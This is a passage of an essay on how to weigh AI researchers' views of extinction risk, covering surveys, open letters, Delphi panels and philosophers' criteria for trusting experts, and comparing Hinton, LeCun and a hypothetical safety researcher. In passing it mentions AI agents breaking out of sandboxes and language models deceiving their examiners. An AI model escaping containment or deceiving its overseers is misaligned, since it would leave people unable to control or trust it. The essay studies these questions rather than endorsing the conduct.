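The AI Impacts *FAQ* on the 2023 survey, written by survey leader Katja Grace, gives several reasons to expect little bias from who chose to respond. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", respondents were paid, and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. The response rate was 15%, higher than the roughly 10% that research on surveys would predict for such a long list of invitations. The groups that replied less often did not all lean the same way. Women expected less extreme outcomes,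 good or bad, while people with a first degree from Asia gave higher estimates of risk.

Grace's best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Worried people who were keen to take part can't have produced that figure. But if people who have barely considered the question give the same median as those who have, the 5% looks less like the product of expertise and more like a round number for "unlikely but possible". Grace says there is little reason to think such forecasts are highly reliable. She values them because they disprove what people used to claim, that nobody working in AI was worried.

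The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but this need not mean that opinion changed sharply. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump when only a few answers change. In 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, had already answered 10% or more (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). If two or three in a hundred of the 2024 respondents had given lower answers, the pooled median would have stayed below 10%.

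Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines after the 2023 survey said researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. But the question also covered permanent disempowerment, which people could survive. Wording had an even larger effect on another question in the 2024 survey. Respondents gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Portfolio reports that the survey team can't fully explain the 56-year gap. Answers to the extinction question are more consistent, with medians of 5% or 10% for all three versions in 2023, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

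Karanam thinks the UCL results correct the impression that AI researchers are preoccupied with extinction. More respondents named malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%) than existential risk. Adding the answers about alignment and control and about disempowerment brings the total for existential risk to at most 8.4%. But a researcher can take extinction seriously and still worry more about something else. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% might name misinformation because she considers it certain.

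The two surveys rank the worries similarly. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, while about 45% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. The UCL answers are good evidence against the claim that most researchers think mainly about extinction, but weak evidence of how likely they think it is. They may also be less representative, because AI Impacts puts the UCL survey's response rate at 4% and criticizes it for not making clear how invitees were chosen.

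Field looked for the source of the disagreement and found two clusters of belief. People who expect AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that anyone can switch off a misbehaving system and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who expect systems to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to reject all this. The less worried people were also less familiar with safety research. Among all 111 respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. It is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek some of the same means, such as staying switched on. (Field's summary says that only 21% had heard of it, but that is probably the share who knew it at least fairly well.)

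Perhaps some sceptics would worry if they read more about safety, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about it, and people who find the first argument unconvincing have little reason to learn the names of the others. Safety researchers knew somewhat less about ordinary machine learning concepts. Field received 111 answers from the 1,090 people he e-mailed, and only about ten came from safety researchers, so his comparisons between professions are shaky.

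Pew's result is compatible with all of this, because an expert can expect AI to benefit the United States and still see a one-in-ten chance that it ends in disaster. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel mostly forecasts the pace of progress, and its members differ widely. The highest quarter expects AI-discovered drugs to make up 50% of sales of newly approved drugs in the United States in 2040, and the lowest quarter expects 10%. One question asks what percentage of panellists will choose each of three scenarios in 2030 as the best match for reality. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's announcement, noticed that a panellist who is sure of rapid progress but expects her colleagues to deny it would give the rapid-progress scenario a low figure, which readers could mistake for doubt about rapid progress.

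News reports can give different impressions of the same survey. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reported that almost 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reported that more than half favoured slowing or stopping it. Both figures can be correct, since the second includes researchers who wanted to stop development. Neither headline mentions that 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run.

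### Open letters

The best-known open letter on AI risk is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety published in May 2023. It says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Bengio and company leaders such as Sam Altman, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that the warnings should be taken seriously because so many leading experts signed, many of them independent of industry.

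It is fair to infer from the signatures only that the danger merits investigation. They show that some serious scientists are worried, and because the signatures are public, a reader can look up each person's field and employer, which isn't possible with an anonymous survey.

Open letters can't show how opinion is divided, because nobody counts the people who read a letter and decline to sign. In a field of 20,000 researchers, about as many as AI Impacts invited to its survey, a letter would get 1,000 signatures if 5% agreed with it and all of them signed, or if half agreed and one in ten of those signed. The lack of an equally long list of sceptics is weak evidence that few researchers are sceptical, since people seldom campaign to say that nothing terrible will happen.

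A self-selected group can give very different answers from surveyed researchers. Before a public event on AI and existential risk at Harvard University, audience members answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer fell between 40% and 60%, about ten times the researchers' 5%. The organisers had changed the wording slightly and asked the question more than two years later, but they think self-selection also explains part of the gap. People who sign a letter about extinction have selected themselves too, though many of them know far more about AI than a public audience does.

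The meaning of a signature also depends on the text. The 2023 statement contains no probability, date or policy, so a researcher who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 90% could both sign it. The letter from the same spring called for a six-month pause. Someone might refuse to sign that because she saw no danger, or because she saw a grave one and thought a pause would only help less careful companies. The two lists of names therefore reflect opinions about different things.

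### Panels

A panel's membership is fixed before it reports, so outsiders at least know how many people could have objected. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a panel of 272 experts from many countries who took part in a Delphi study in late 2025. Organisers of a Delphi study question the same people in several rounds and normally show them a summary of the group's answers before they revise their own. Assuming development continues as usual, the panel gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years.

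"Catastrophic" here has a low threshold. It covers more than a million deaths but also a loss of more than $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause. NDTV reported the result as a 10% chance that AI causes catastrophic harm, but one can't combine the separate figures without knowing how the risks are related. If all 18 risks described the same disaster, its probability could be little more than 10%. If they were independent and each had a probability of exactly 10%, the chance of at least one happening would be 85%.

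The rounds also affect how much the panel's agreement proves. A member who moves towards the average adds to the evidence if a colleague has answered her objection, but not if she moves only because it is the average, as Goldman's reflector would. A careful report would print both the first round, which is the better guide to what experts thought separately, and the last, which may be the better guide to which opinions survived criticism.

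Governments nominate the advisory panel of the International AI Safety Report, and the UN General Assembly appoints the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Membership therefore doesn't depend simply on who feels strongly enough to sign something, but whoever chooses the members gains influence. A government can nominate a sceptic if it wants light regulation, or someone who is alarmed if it wants strict regulation. Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, also signed the 2023 statement, as International Business Times mentions. That doesn't discredit the report, but readers who treat the two documents as separate endorsements count him twice.

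A text written jointly by a panel can be stronger evidence of agreement than a list of signatures. If every member must accept each sentence, any member can insist on softening a warning or reassurance that they think goes too far. A clear warning is then strong evidence of agreement, provided the panel included real sceptics. A vague sentence is much harder to interpret, because the members may all have been unsure, or they may have held confident but opposing views and found no clearer wording they could all accept.

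A panel's average estimate can hide disagreement among its members. If ten members all put the risk at 10%, the average is the same as if five said 0% and five said 20%. Readers can tell these cases apart only if the panel publishes each member's estimate or lets those who disagree sign a dissent.

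## Criteria for telling which researchers merit attention

When a panellist signs a dissent, readers have to decide how seriously to take her. They could read her reasons, let her opinion shift theirs a little, or adopt it outright. People who argue about whether someone is "worth listening to" often treat these as a single decision, although each needs a different standard.

### A hearing, some weight, or deference

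A view deserves a hearing if the reasons for it are worth studying. The speaker should know some part of the subject, report the evidence accurately and make a claim specific enough that someone could show it to be wrong. She does not have to be likely to be right. An anonymous essay could meet this standard, because readers can judge its reasons without knowing who wrote it.

An opinion deserves some weight if the speaker would be more likely to hold it if it were true than if it were false, which gives it a likelihood ratio above 1. Whether an opinion deserves weight is a separate question from whether the speaker's arguments deserve a hearing. Grundmann mentions the Indian mathematician Ramanujan, who found correct solutions to hard problems without having proofs of them. Colleagues who asked for his reasons would have learned little, but his opinion deserved a great deal of weight. The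 opinion of a lobbyist who would defend his client's position whatever the facts deserves no weight, but his argument might still be good.

Deference is more demanding than attention. On Grundmann's account, a layperson who defers to an authority accepts her judgements in a field regardless of his other reasons. He is entitled to do so because she has considered more of the evidence and reasons better from it, so adding his own reasons would probably make his answer worse. Levy and Varley use the word in a milder sense, to mean taking other people's opinions and the shape of their debates very seriously.

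Suppose a listener who puts a claim at 20% defers to a researcher who puts it at 90%. His odds rise from 1:4 to 9:1, a factor of 36. Unless she has already taken account of everything behind his 20%, that change is justified only if she is 36 times as likely to affirm the claim when it is true as when it is false. Even if she always affirmed it when it was true, she could affirm it no more than about 3 times in 100 when it was false. For the expert in the earlier example, who was right two times in three, this likelihood ratio was 2.

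Bach, in *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status*, notes that experts outperform novices in meteorology, chess and livestock judging, where trainees get direct feedback, but generally not in clinical psychiatry or long-term political forecasting. Forecasting human extinction is more like political forecasting, but a layperson could reasonably defer to a researcher's report of how a model behaved in her laboratory, which is more like livestock judging.

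### Goldman's criteria and Anderson's

Goldman's five sources of evidence are meant to help a novice choose between two experts. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson looked for signs by which citizens could tell which scientists to trust, since they vote on policies that depend on science they can't check.

| Criterion | Proposed by | What a listener looks for |
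|---|---|---|
| Performance in argument | Goldman | Which expert can answer the other's objections |
| Agreement | Goldman | How many other experts take each side |
| Appraisal by meta-experts | Goldman | Degrees, posts and ratings from people who judge experts |
| Interests and biases | Goldman | Who gains if the audience believes the claim |
| Track record | Goldman | Whether earlier answers turned out right |
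| Expertise | Anderson | Degrees, active research, major grants and awards |
| Honesty | Anderson | No fraud, cherry-picked evidence or misrepresented opponents |
| Epistemic responsibility | Anderson | Submitting work to peer review, replying to critics |
| Consensus | Anderson | What trustworthy experts agree on |

Anderson ranks expertise in a hierarchy that rises from a bachelor's degree to a master's to a doctorate, with scientists who have won major awards near the top. One sign of irresponsibility is "dialogic irrationality", such as ignoring critics' refutations of a claim and continuing to repeat it. She tried her criteria on global warming and concluded that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web could apply them easily. That seems fair for a subject on which the experts agree. On AI risk, a citizen who followed her instructions would find both Hinton and LeCun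 near the top of the hierarchy, and would then look for a consensus among experts and not find one.

Grundmann's own proposal has the same problem. He would have laypeople treat members of the scientific community as experts and believe what most of them agree on, unless they learn that the community has stopped working properly, as Soviet biology did under Lysenko. Both Hinton and LeCun qualify as experts by this method, so it doesn't help laypeople choose between them. It might also exclude a self-taught safety researcher. Grundmann does make the useful point that signs of dishonesty or bias are a good reason to distrust someone, but their absence is hardly a reason to trust her, because people who know nothing about a subject can be honest and impartial too.

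Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence, because some claims that only experts can judge at first can later be checked by anyone. Almost nobody alive in 2000 could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. He adds that some correct answers are hard to explain as luck, such as a doctor's choice of the one medicine among tens of thousands that cures a patient. By the same reasoning, a researcher who correctly predicts how a model will get round a safeguard gives stronger evidence of expertise than one who predicts only that it will.

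A proven record can also support trust in other people. Goldman thinks that if someone has repeatedly been right, a novice may infer that the people she trained are probably competent, and may ask her whether others are competent. This matters for researchers unknown to the public, since they seldom have a public record of their own.

Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, note that Goldman gives no details on how to combine the criteria. They suggest that the basic idea is to accept whichever expert scores higher and isn't likely to be biased. Adding up scores would count some judgements twice, because degrees, citations and prizes often come from the same colleagues. It also doesn't help when one expert has better credentials and the other has a better track record.

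### Performance in argument

Goldman describes two ways a listener can learn from an argument. In direct justification, the listener checks the premises and sees that they support the conclusion. When the premises are esoteric, the listener has to rely on indirect justification, which means watching how the experts argue and inferring which of them knows more. Goldman imagines a debate in which one expert replies to every piece of evidence her opponent offers, while her opponent never answers her evidence. A novice can't tell whether her replies are sound but can see that only she has them, and Goldman takes that as some evidence that she has greater expertise.

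He trusts speed and smoothness much less, because a quick answer may come from having considered the objection before or from good coaching. He cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer, who warns that demeanour is an especially poor guide where people will pay a lot for it, as they did in the time of the Greek sophists and still do in adversarial courts. Public debate about AI probably has a market for demeanour too, since a company has every reason to send its most persuasive speaker.

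Grundmann doubts that fluent argument is a sign of expertise and gives this criterion almost no weight. He points out that novices would have to be experts themselves to count only the good replies. But outsiders can still see some features of a reply that are better signs of expertise than fluency.

One criterion is whether a researcher's reply answers the objection. A listener can write the objection down and check whether it could be repeated word for word after the reply, which would mean the reply hadn't answered it. For example, LeCun said that OpenAI's sandboxes were badly designed, but this doesn't explain why a good sandbox would hold a far more capable system. Hinton's statement that the agents are getting smarter very quickly leaves open why engineers couldn't improve their defences just as quickly. A novice may not know which objection is strongest, but the speaker's opponent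 can usually provide it.

Another is whether the speaker says what would change her mind, and whether her answer is consistent. Her present credence in a claim must equal the average of the credences she expects to have after a test, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is:

credence now = P(pass) × credence after a pass + P(fail) × credence after a fail

Suppose a researcher is 50% confident that AI systems will escape human control, and thinks a new containment method has an even chance of passing a hard test. If a pass would lower her confidence to 30%, a failure must raise it to 70%, because the two possible levels must average to her current 50%. A sceptic who would find a pass reassuring but blame a failure only on careless engineers makes the same mistake as an alarmed researcher who would count a failure but ignore a pass. Readers can detect either mistake with the same arithmetic.

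A listener can also check whether a speaker keeps to the same event and time span. Some who warn of extinction cite fraud or job losses as support, and some who dismiss that risk point out that today's chatbots are harmless. Writing down the original claim, with its date, reveals the change. The check is easier when speakers give numbers. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is inconsistent with a 5% chance of any catastrophe within twenty, because the second estimate covers a broader event over a longer period and so can't be lower.

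These checks catch evasive and muddled speakers, but a careful speaker who is wrong will pass them, and a nervous expert on live television may fail. They are therefore worth applying to people's writing as well as their speech, because writers have time to think and readers can't see them hesitate.

### Levy's objection

Neil Levy, who argued that a platform is evidence about a speaker, is much more pessimistic about what novices can do with such evidence. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues roughly as follows:

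1. Goldman's criteria are supposed to let novices tell good trust from bad, and not merely to describe how people come to trust anyone.
2. In disputes that persist, both sides appear to satisfy the criteria.
3. It takes knowledge of the field to tell which side really satisfies them.
4. Novices lack that knowledge, so their verdicts are at least as unreliable as those of epistemic trespassers.
5. Novices can therefore use the criteria only to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, which doesn't help anyone who relies on the wrong sources.

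The description slightly overstates Goldman's aim. He calls his paper exploratory and his conclusion mixed, and he says that novices will only occasionally know an expert's record. His claim holds if his criteria work some of the time.

Levy gives good examples of disputes in which both sides appear to meet the criteria. Climate sceptics could cite Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, and opponents of Covid vaccines could cite Robert Malone, who calls himself the inventor of the technology behind some of the vaccines. People who reject a scientific consensus accuse mainstream scientists of chasing grants, and mainstream scientists accuse them of serving industry. AI risk fits the pattern, with Turing laureates and charges of self-interest on both sides. But these are all disputes that the criteria failed to settle. Levy himself remarks that if a criterion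 could have settled a dispute, people would usually have used it already. The criteria could therefore settle most disputes and still look useless to someone who studied only the unsettled ones.

Levy's claim that applying the criteria takes expertise is convincing for some of them. To judge whether scientists are independent enough, a novice would have to know how much they ought to rely on each other, which differs between computational linguistics and the study of glaciers. Track records can mislead too. A mechanic whose new brake pads work has shown that he can fit them, but not that the car needed them. The claim is much less convincing for the checks described above. Nobody needs to understand neural networks to notice that two probabilities are inconsistent, that a speaker has misquoted an opponent, or that a dated forecast failed. Levy also concedes in a footnote that choosing between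 two experts' answers arguably takes less expertise than working out an answer from scratch.

The comparison with trespassing shows that novices should be modest, but it doesn't show that their judgements are worthless. A judge who does slightly better than chance still provides a little evidence. But a novice doesn't know how unreliable he is, so he has reason to let his verdict on a speaker change his views only slightly.

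Levy concludes that people mostly extend trust they already have, which seems largely right as a description. A Fox News viewer and a New York Times reader both respond sensibly to the same small cues, such as a caption naming an expert's institution, and rely on the outlet to have chosen well. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo give Levy further support by finding close parallels between Goldman's list and the psychologist Hugo Mercier's account of how people ordinarily judge messages. People already consider a speaker's past performance, her incentives and what the majority thinks, so a list of criteria tells them little new. The two philosophers add that Goldman assumes a competent and unbiased novice, whereas people also depart from this ideal in systematic ways.

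The conclusion would not follow if some trust rested on checks that anyone can make. Goldman's chain of trust starts from such a check, a track record that novices can verify. On AI, the chain can reach only people who have forecast the next year's models well, and perhaps those they vouch for. But in the forecasting tournament, accuracy on short-range questions had almost no relation to opinions about long-run danger, so a novice can't confidently extend the chain to claims about extinction, and Levy is probably right on that question.

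He also grants that the criteria filter out some bad testimony, which is more useful than he makes it sound. Such a filter can help listeners decide who deserves a hearing, though not whom to defer to. Suppose that 20 of 100 possible speakers understand a question well, and that a set of checks eliminates half of the other 80 but only 2 of the 20. Of the 58 speakers left, 18 understand the question, which raises their share from 20% to 31%. But if coaching gets nine in ten of the uninformed speakers through the checks, the share stays at 20%.

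In *Intellectual Virtue Signaling*, Levy (2023) treats it as a warning sign when people without relevant expertise rush to give opinions on one newsworthy topic after another. A listener can check for this in a few minutes by looking up which topics a commentator claimed authority on last year. Using this as a filter would exclude some people who warn about AI and some who dismiss the risk, but it would not exclude Hinton or LeCun.

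Levy wants to improve institutions rather than novices' own judgment. When cities grew too large for buyers to know sellers personally, trade associations and governments found other ways to guarantee quality. He thinks public debate needs something similar to make genuine experts more visible than charlatans. The suggestion is attractive where somebody can tell the two apart, but on AI risk, whoever ran such an institution would have to choose between Hinton and LeCun, or show both.

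### When experts change their minds

Hinton and Bengio promoted AI to journalists for years before they began to warn about it in 2023, and many people found their warnings more persuasive for that reason. In *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion*, a philosophy dissertation, Bennington (2020) argues that people should sometimes give an expert's testimony more weight because she has changed her mind. He sets four conditions. She should still share her colleagues' basic methods and standards, she should seem to have changed her mind because of evidence, no bias should explain the change better than the evidence does, and her new view should lead to successful predictions.

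His example of a conversion that counts is Georg Rheticus, a mathematician who travelled to Poland in 1539 to find out whether Copernicus could be right that the earth moves round the sun. Within four months he was convinced. In the older model, one construction gave the moon's position and another gave its apparent size, and nobody could fit the two together. Copernicus's system had no such inconsistencies. Rheticus explained this in detail to his former teacher, who believed the earth stood still.

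Bennington contrasts him with the scientist C. C. Little, who wrote in 1944 that it was unwise to fill the lungs repeatedly with the fine particles in tobacco smoke. Little later became the first scientific director of the tobacco industry's research committee, and by 1960 he no longer thought it unwise. He cited smokers who didn't have cancer as evidence, but smoking can cause cancer without causing it in every smoker. His new job explains the change better than any discovery does.

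Critics could object that Rheticus impresses people only because he turned out to be right. Bennington replies that Rheticus was a respected scholar in his own time. His reply doesn't quite answer the objection, because the tobacco industry presumably hired Little for his scientific standing. AI risk is a harder test of the four conditions because nobody knows the outcome yet.

Hinton meets the first two criteria fairly well. He did not abandon the methods of his field, and *The Epistemic Authority of Deep Learning Pioneers* traces his alarm to his technical judgement about backpropagation. A listener would want the same detail about Bengio, namely which result changed his mind and whether he had said beforehand that such a result would.

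Bias is harder to rule out. Hinton and Bengio had built their reputations on the technology, so it would have been easier to go on praising it. But people can also gain fame by changing their minds. Bennington discusses the Harvard astronomer Avi Loeb, whose colleagues criticized him for suggesting that an alien craft may be in the solar system. Loeb's willingness to endure this might show that he has strong evidence, or that he likes attention. Hinton and Bengio already had plenty of attention. Bengio took his post at LawZero after he changed his mind, so the post, unlike Little's job, can't have caused the change, though it might make it harder for him to change back.

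AI systems have kept improving quickly since 2023, which fits the part of Hinton's warning about capabilities. Nothing comparable has tested his claim that people will lose control of them. If his change of mind earns him extra credibility, it should therefore apply mainly to his view of how capable the systems will become.

A researcher's conversion to a view can be stronger evidence for it than another's steady conviction, because a change of mind is less predictable. Suppose that, after several years of new results, 9% of researchers who at first doubted that AI is dangerous become convinced if the danger is real, and 3% if it isn't. A conversion then has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises a listener's credence from 50% to 75%. Suppose also that, of the researchers who believed in the danger from the start, 95% still believe in it if it is real and 80% if it isn't. Their persistence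 has a ratio of only 1.19, which raises the listener's credence from 50% to 54%. If 8% of doubters would follow fashion and become convinced even without any danger, the ratio for a conversion falls to about 1.1.

Doubters who stay doubtful are evidence too. With the same figures, 91% of them keep their doubts if the danger is real and 97% if it isn't, a ratio of 0.94. It would take about 17 such doubters, judging independently, to offset the evidence from one convert. LeCun saw the same advances as Hinton and kept his view, which is therefore weak evidence that the danger isn't real. Reporters are much more likely to write about the convert than about the 17 doubters. A fair count would also include anyone who used to be worried and no longer is. Bennington likewise advises novices to notice which way most converts are going.

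Researchers who have long held a view deserve more weight than recent converts if they predicted the developments that changed the converts' minds. A researcher who said in 2015 that language models would soon write working programs, and explained why, has a better claim to attention than one who became alarmed after seeing them do it. Converts show a willingness to learn by admitting they were wrong, perhaps for decades, but a listener may fairly ask what their mistake was and whether they still make it.

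### Three researchers compared

The table applies the criteria to Hinton, LeCun and a hypothetical researcher whom no journalist has called. She finished her doctorate three years ago, tests whether language models deceive the people who examine them, and works for a non-profit that expects AI to be dangerous.

| Criterion | Hinton | LeCun | Little-known safety researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance in argument | Disputed: admits nobody can estimate the risk, but reporters attach his range to different outcomes | Disputed: blames the July break-in on bad engineering, but gave Fortune no probability or time span | Unknown: nobody has questioned her in public, though anyone can read her papers |
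| Agreement and consensus | Disputed: Bengio shares his alarm, LeCun doesn't | Disputed: about half of surveyed researchers put the risk below 10%, but few of those he studied with most closely share his calm | Unknown: her co-authors agree with her, but they had the same training |
| Credentials and expertise | Known: Turing Award and Nobel Prize, for neural networks | Known: Turing Award, for neural networks | Known: doctorate and reviewed papers on deception in models, no prizes |
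| Interests | Partly known: left Google in 2023, and his warnings bring him an audience | Partly known: became head of AI research at Facebook in 2013, and promotes his own approach to AI | Known: worried donors pay her salary |
| Track record | Known and mixed: right about neural networks, wrong about radiologists | Known and mixed: right about neural networks, apparently wrong about what text can teach a machine | Unknown: too few dated predictions |
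| Honesty | No known fraud | No known fraud | Partly known: another laboratory has repeated one of her results |
| Epistemic responsibility | Partly known: has conceded that he spoke too broadly about radiologists | Disputed: debated his critics in public, but maintains his claim about text | Known: publishes results that count against her own view |
| Change of mind | Known: became alarmed in 2023 | Known: has kept his view | Unknown |

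An "unknown" in the table doesn't count against anyone. If a listener has no record of the young researcher's forecasts, that gap has a likelihood ratio of 1, and he should judge her by the rest of the column. A producer in a hurry may well mistake the gaps for weakness, though an interviewer could begin to fill several of them in an hour.

All three deserve a hearing. Hinton's and LeCun's opinions deserve some weight on how capable AI systems will become, but much of that weight cancels because they disagree. The young researcher's opinion should count for more than either of theirs on whether today's models deceive their examiners, and a layperson could defer to her about the result that another laboratory has repeated. None has earned deference on human extinction, because nothing in the table suggests a likelihood ratio near 36.

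### The symmetry test

Any criterion becomes useless if a listener applies it only to people he already disagrees with. He can guard against this by asking whether he would accept the criterion if it favoured the other side.

The Turing Award is as much a reason to believe LeCun as it is to believe Hinton, and anyone who dismisses LeCun over his claim about text should also remember Hinton's prediction about radiologists. This test works well for changes of mind because the reverse case is easy to imagine. Bengio could study the danger further and announce that he now thinks it slight. If people who were impressed by his change of mind in 2023 would be less impressed by this one, they were probably responding to his conclusion.

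Some rules that sound neutral favour one side of the dispute. Counting only people who know the safety literature would favour those who warn of AI risk, since Field's survey found that the less worried researchers knew less of it. Counting only people who have built large models would exclude Yudkowsky. Each side could plausibly defend its own rule. It would be fairer to require that every speaker, whatever her background, be able to state the main argument against her view in terms its defenders accept.

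A criterion can pass the test and still be bad. Believing the taller of two experts would pass, because a listener can apply that rule evenly to both sides. The test also doesn't answer Levy's objection, because a listener who relies on bad sources can apply every criterion evenly and still trust the wrong people. But a novice can use it to catch his own inconsistency without any expertise.

A legislator with a free hour may be justified in hearing a warning before a reassurance, because ignoring a true warning about extinction would do more harm than ignoring a true reassurance. Restrictions can also do harm, such as by delaying medical research, so the legislator should still hear the reassurance. The stakes can affect who is heard first, but they don't make anyone more reliable, so they are no reason to give a warning more weight.

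Even sound criteria can conflict. Relying on consensus means discounting a researcher who alone changes her mind, though her change of mind may be the best sign that the consensus is out of date. Judging by prizes favours older researchers, though the people who know the newest systems are often young and unknown. The sharpest conflict is between knowledge and independence, because many of those who know most about frontier models are paid by the companies that build them. Excluding everyone with a stake would rule out most of the best-informed people. It makes more sense to give an employee's inside knowledge the most weight when she describes what a model did in a test, and her employer's interests the most weight when she recommends a law.
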